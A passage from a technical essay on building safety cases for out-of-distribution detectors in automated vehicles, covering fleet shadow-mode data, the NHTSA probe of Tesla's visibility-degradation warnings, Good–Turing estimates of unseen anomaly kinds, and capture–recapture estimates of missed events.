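The method assumes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state, that errors occur in clusters and that the available features distinguish those clusters from the correct cases. If either assumption fails, the search may do no better than picking inputs at random. The search is also limited to the collection it receives, so it reduces the gap only as far as that collection contains things nobody selected. The researchers had deliberately removed the white and brown dogs from the training data but left them in the test data, so there was something to find. A team that searches only recordings from dry summer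 roads won't find the detector's failures on ice.

### Claiming only the listed shifts

A team can avoid the circular argument by claiming less. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims always depend on the context, which the ODD defines. A team could narrow the claim further to say, for example, that the detector misses at most 0.5% of model errors caused by crates, deer, and fog with a visibility of 50 to 300 m. The team can then support each part of the claim by testing that condition.

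Röchner and colleagues recommend something similar for research. They want benchmarks to group applications into scenarios by shared properties, such as the type of anomaly, the type of data and the time available for processing. A good result on one dataset is then better evidence that a detector will do well on another dataset in the same scenario, though they say it can't guarantee similar performance.

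A narrow claim is honest and useful, but it doesn't close the gap between the listed kinds and all the outliers the car meets. In the opening example, the team could truthfully report a miss rate of 6% on the listed kinds, and the car would still miss 16.8% of the outliers it meets. If the safety case covers only the listed kinds, the team has to explain what happens with the rest. It could reduce how often unlisted kinds occur, for example by limiting the vehicle to a fenced airport road with regular inspections. The team also has to settle the list before testing starts, because otherwise it could remove the kinds that its detector handles badly.

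### Checking what the detector accepts

A team can also examine the inputs that the detector accepts and judge whether it should have accepted them. Unlike the other approaches, which start from outliers and test whether the detector rejects them, this doesn't require listing the outliers in advance.

One version limits how much the detector accepts. For example, the procedure of Garov and Chaudhuri accepts only inputs close to the training data. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* considers comparing detectors by the volume of the region they accept. At the same false alarm rate, a detector with a smaller accepted region leaves less room for unknown outliers. According to the paper, this cautious choice probably loses some performance if the known anomalies do represent future ones, and the volume estimate is unstable when anomalies contaminate the familiar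 data.

A small volume doesn't prove a low miss rate, because the unknown outliers may be concentrated inside it. For images, the team would probably measure volume in the model's internal feature space, where unknown outliers may not be separated from familiar inputs. The comparison therefore reduces the gap only if unknown outliers are spread fairly widely over the feature space, the same kind of assumption the learnability theorems require.

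The other version samples from ordinary recordings. The team draws accepted frames at random, and people check each one for a model error or an object that the detector should have rejected. If 3,000 independent frames contain no such failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of accepted frames contain one. This limit covers every kind of outlier in the recorded population, including kinds nobody has named, so the method reduces the gap.

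But the limit is weak compared with what a car needs. At 30 frames a second, failing on 0.1% of frames would still mean about 108 failures an hour. Rare hazards may also be missing from the recordings. A type of object that a car meets once per million kilometers has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 km of driving.

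## What data from vehicles in use can show

Vehicles in use are the only source of outliers that no tester chose. Records of ordinary driving can therefore contain kinds of hazard that are missing from every test set, such as a mattress falling off a truck or low sun shining through a dusty windshield. People still influence which outliers a fleet meets, because they decide where and when to drive. For example, cars sold mostly in California will meet little snow.

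### Running the detector silently

A team can collect such a record before anything depends on the detector. In shadow mode, the detector runs in ordinary vehicles and stores its scores, but its alarms have no effect on the car or the driver. The team can then measure the alarm rate on real roads and use the stored scores to calculate how many alarms there would have been at any other threshold.

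A fleet covers distances that test drivers can't. The earlier safety budget required 598 model errors on shifted inputs, which take about three million kilometers of recordings to collect. A thousand cars that each drive 40 km a day cover that distance in 75 days. Finding the errors is harder, because if the cars upload only the frames that triggered an alarm, the team will see correct and false alarms but no misses. The cars should therefore also save a random sample of the frames the detector accepted, along with moments when the driver suddenly braked or swerved.

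According to *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), Tesla announced shadow mode in response to a 2016 crash in which neither Autopilot nor the driver recognized a truck with white sides against a bright sky. Autopilot had by then completed over 200 million kilometers of successful testing. Later work by Mauritz and colleagues extended the idea to check during each drive whether the driving function works correctly and whether it is operating in a known environment.

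The architecture that Aslam and colleagues describe uses a separate monitor for each question. The situation monitor compares the current situation with those that the developers considered, which is close to what an OOD detector does. The function monitor checks for errors without access to the right answer. It calculates a safety zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle and size, then compares the objects that a camera model and a laser scanner model detect in that zone. If the two lists differ by more than a set threshold, at least one of them is probably wrong.

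For testing a detector, the most useful recordings are those in which the function monitor reports a disagreement while the situation monitor reports a known environment. Each shows either an ordinary error on a familiar input or an outlier that the detector missed, and a person can determine which by looking at the recording. The function monitor also misses some errors, because it reports no disagreement when both of the models it compares overlook the same object. Evidence for it is also limited so far. Aslam and colleagues tested only the function monitor, in a few planned scenarios with a model car in a laboratory.

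Shadow mode can't show what would happen after an alarm, such as whether the driver would notice a warning or the car would slow down in time. If a person is driving while the whole automated system runs silently, the recordings reflect that person's habits. People slow down in thick fog or stay at home, so the system may later drive through fog at speeds that the log doesn't contain.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera warnings

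The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating the "degradation detection system" in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which has a job similar to that of an OOD detector. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras and requires constant driver supervision. The detection system is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the detection system in 2021, when the company began to drop radar from its cars.

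NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of reduced visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

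On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and narrows the suspected problem to the degradation detection system. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

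These are the agency's interpretations of particular crashes. It has not found the system defective, and in July 2026 it still used the term "alleged defect". Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) reports that the upgraded investigation could become the basis for a recall and that Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This result is a weak basis for judging the update, because even if the nine crashes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes it might affect would run from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA is concerned that the updated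 system also fails to detect poor visibility or warn the driver appropriately, and plans to analyze six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, makes 24 numbered requests. Many are for the same evidence that a safety case for an OOD detector needs:

- For two updates called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA wants the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also wants the classification threshold and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences.
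- Tesla has to list the conditions in which FSD stays engaged, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognize.
- For each handover condition, NHTSA wants the time from when the obstruction first comes into view until the system recognizes it, and the further delays before the alert and before FSD disengages.
- Tesla has to describe changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on misses.
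- NHTSA also wants the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, and a detailed description of the detection logic.

The requested delays would let a tester measure whether the system warns the driver in time. If a correct alarm comes two seconds late at 110 km/h, the car travels about 61 m during the delay. The mileage is needed to turn the nine crashes into a crash rate per kilometer. To calculate a miss rate, NHTSA would also need to know how often the cameras were impaired and how often the system then warned the driver. Tesla's counts of misses and correct alarms could give a miss rate, but only for the images in its test set.

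These documents don't show how Tesla built the detector. NHTSA's questions about training sets and a classification threshold are weak evidence that it is a trained classifier. A classifier trained to recognize fog and glare would also differ from an OOD detector, which should react to conditions absent from training. The case therefore can't be used to rank detection methods.

### Tesla's response

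Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), dated 18 December, Tesla argues that publishing its first response would help competitors because the response explains how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla investigates incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

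Tesla's public statements are more confident than its analysis of the nine crashes. In the July letter, NHTSA quotes a company post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this matches what the system was designed to do and has done in tests. The answer affects when the detector should raise an alarm. If whiteouts are outside the ODD, it should do so in every one, but if they are inside, it should do so only when the cameras can no longer support safe driving.

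NHTSA originally asked Tesla to answer all of its requests by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes and on false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection logic and test counts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

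### How often a new kind will appear

Nine crashes are too few for most statistics, but a fleet's log of unusual events can grow to thousands. The team can sort them into kinds, such as loose cargo or glare from wet asphalt, and estimate how often the next one will be of a kind that isn't in the log. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking. If the log holds N anomalies and f₁ of them are the only example of their kind, then

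chance that the next logged anomaly is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / N

Suppose the log holds 1,000 anomalies, of which 40 are of kinds seen only once. If the next anomaly comes from the same mix as the logged ones, the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This is because if one of the logged anomalies is removed at random, there is a 4% chance that the other 999 include none of its kind.

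If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, the estimate's approximate 95% range is 2.3% to 5.7%. The estimate also depends on how people sort the events. Putting crates, boxes and suitcases in separate kinds produces more single examples than calling all of them "cargo", so the team has to fix the sorting rules before counting. If thirty cars pass the same mattress in one morning, it should count as one event, because counting it thirty times would overstate how often such events recur.

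Good–Turing estimates the share of outliers that belong to untested kinds, which is part of what the circularity argument lacked. In the earlier example that share was 20%, and the overall miss rate could be as high as 24.8%. Suppose the team adds every logged kind to its tests and the detector still misses 6% of the tested outliers. If only 4% of future outliers are of other kinds, the overall miss rate lies between 5.8%, if the detector catches all of those, and 9.8%, if it misses them all.

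The 4% doesn't show how many new kinds remain or how dangerous they are. A single kind that made up 4% of anomalies would almost certainly be in the log already, so the 4% must be spread over many rare kinds. There could be a few dozen of them or many thousands. The 4% also applies only while the mix of anomalies stays the same, so a summer log doesn't give the chance of a new kind in January.

### Events that nobody noticed

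A more serious problem is that the 4% applies to the next logged anomaly, and an event is logged only if a system or a person detects it. If the log saves only what the detector flags, the kinds of anomaly it always misses will never appear there, even as single examples. Good–Turing then gives a low figure when the detector has a large blind spot.

Suppose that while the cars logged 1,000 anomalies, they missed another 200, all of kinds that are not in the log. The estimate is still 4%. But of every 1,200 anomalies on the road, about 40 are of new kinds that the cars would log and 200 are of kinds they would miss, so the true chance that the next anomaly is of a kind not in the log is 20%.

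Crash reports are selective in a different way, because they leave out every failure that didn't end in a crash. If the detector missed heavy glare but the driver saw the car ahead and braked, there is nothing to report. The reports may also leave out some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying and analyzing all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

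### Estimating the misses with a second search

To estimate how many events the log is missing, the team needs a second, independent search of the same drives. It can then apply capture–recapture to the individual events, just as two groups could use the method to estimate how many kinds of failure they had both overlooked.

Suppose the detector found 80 real events in a month of driving, after people had removed the false alarms. An independent audit of the same month found 50, and 40 events were on both lists. The detector therefore caught 40 of the audit's 50 events, or 80%. If the audit's events are typical of all events, the detector caught 80% of those too, so its 80 events are 80% of the total:

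total number of events ≈ (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

The detector missed about 20 of the about 100 events that occurred. The two lists together contain 90 events, so about ten appear on neither list.

The miss rate comes only from the audit, in which the detector missed ten of 50 events. With so few events, the 95% range for the miss rate is roughly 10% to 34%. Demonstrating a miss rate below 0.5% would take a far larger audit, but this one is large enough to show that the detector's miss rate is higher than that.

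The auditors must not know when the detector raised an alarm. If they start from its alarms, they will mostly find events that it caught, and the miss rate will look too low. If they search only the frames it accepted, they will find too few of the events it caught, and the miss rate will look too high. The team also needs a rule for deciding when two entries are the same event, such as treating entries for the same object within ten seconds as one event.

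### Blind spots that both searches share

Even careful auditors may overlook the same events as the detector, especially if they watch video from the same camera. Suppose another 50 events happened in fog so thick that neither the detector nor the auditors detected them. The counts are still 80, 50 and 40, and the estimate is still 100 events with 20% missed. In fact there were 150 events and the detector missed 70, or 47%.

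If the two searches had independently found 80 and 50 of 150 events, they would have had about 27 in common. They had 40 because both were good at finding the same easy events. A larger overlap lowers the estimated total, so when both searches miss the same kinds of events, the estimate of missed events is too low. As with the two groups of people, the counts alone aren't enough to detect this.

A different sensor helps because it can detect things the camera misses, as radar does when glare hides a car. Comparing camera and laser scanner data, as the function monitor of Aslam and colleagues does, reveals some events that no one watching the video would notice. But thick fog weakens a laser scanner too, so both sensors may still miss the same events. The team can also measure the auditors' performance by secretly adding known events to the recordings, for example from drives on which a second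 car recorded the hazard at close range. If the auditors find 90% of those events in clear weather but only 10% in fog, the team should calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of weather and treat the figure for fog as a minimum.

### When to reopen the safety case

A safety case relies on evidence about one version of the system in one set of conditions. The team should decide before release which events will reopen the case, because afterward it will be easy to justify waiting for more data.

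A single outlier of a new kind, if it could cause harm, should lead the team to estimate how often that kind occurs, test the detector on independent examples, and check whether the safety budget still holds. If the team then changes the detector to catch that kind, the next test needs fresh examples. The rate at which new kinds appear also tests the Good–Turing estimate. If the estimate was 4% and 15 of the next 100 logged anomalies are of new kinds, either the mix of anomalies on the road or the way they are sorted has changed.

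Monitoring the alarm rate for changes is easier because it requires no labels. Suppose a fleet normally has 400 alarms a week at the same mileage. If the alarms are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of 20, so 480 alarms would be very unusual. Real alarms come in clusters, so the team would do better to measure the spread over earlier weeks of the same season. A falling rate also needs investigation, because the roads may have become easier or the detector less sensitive. A steady rate is only mildly reassuring, because the total would still be 400 if false alarms rose from 300 to 350 while caught outliers fell from 100 to 50.

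Any update to the model, the camera or the detector should also prompt a new review of the safety case. Changing the camera, or the way the car processes its signal, changes the images that the detector scores. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafes as a result. A safety case would have to include the answer even if the technique works as Tesla claims.

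Changing the model affects the detector even if the detector's code stays the same. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that in November Tesla began releasing a version of FSD with a new vision encoder, the network that turns images into internal features, trained on millions of internet videos. A detector that measures distances between such features would need a new threshold, because the new distances aren't comparable to the old ones. Whether Tesla's detector uses such distances isn't public. With any detector, a new model makes different errors, so the team has to determine again which ones the detector misses. Tesla's claim that the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better is about driving and doesn't show that the warnings improved.

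Some of the old evidence remains useful after a detector is updated. The team can replay the logged anomalies through the new version to find any that the old one caught and the new one misses. The replay contains only what the old version saved, so the new detector should also run in shadow mode before anything depends on it.

Even a change to the warning calls for a new test. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the color of Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Such a change doesn't affect the detector's miss rate, but a driver who is looking away may no longer notice the warning.
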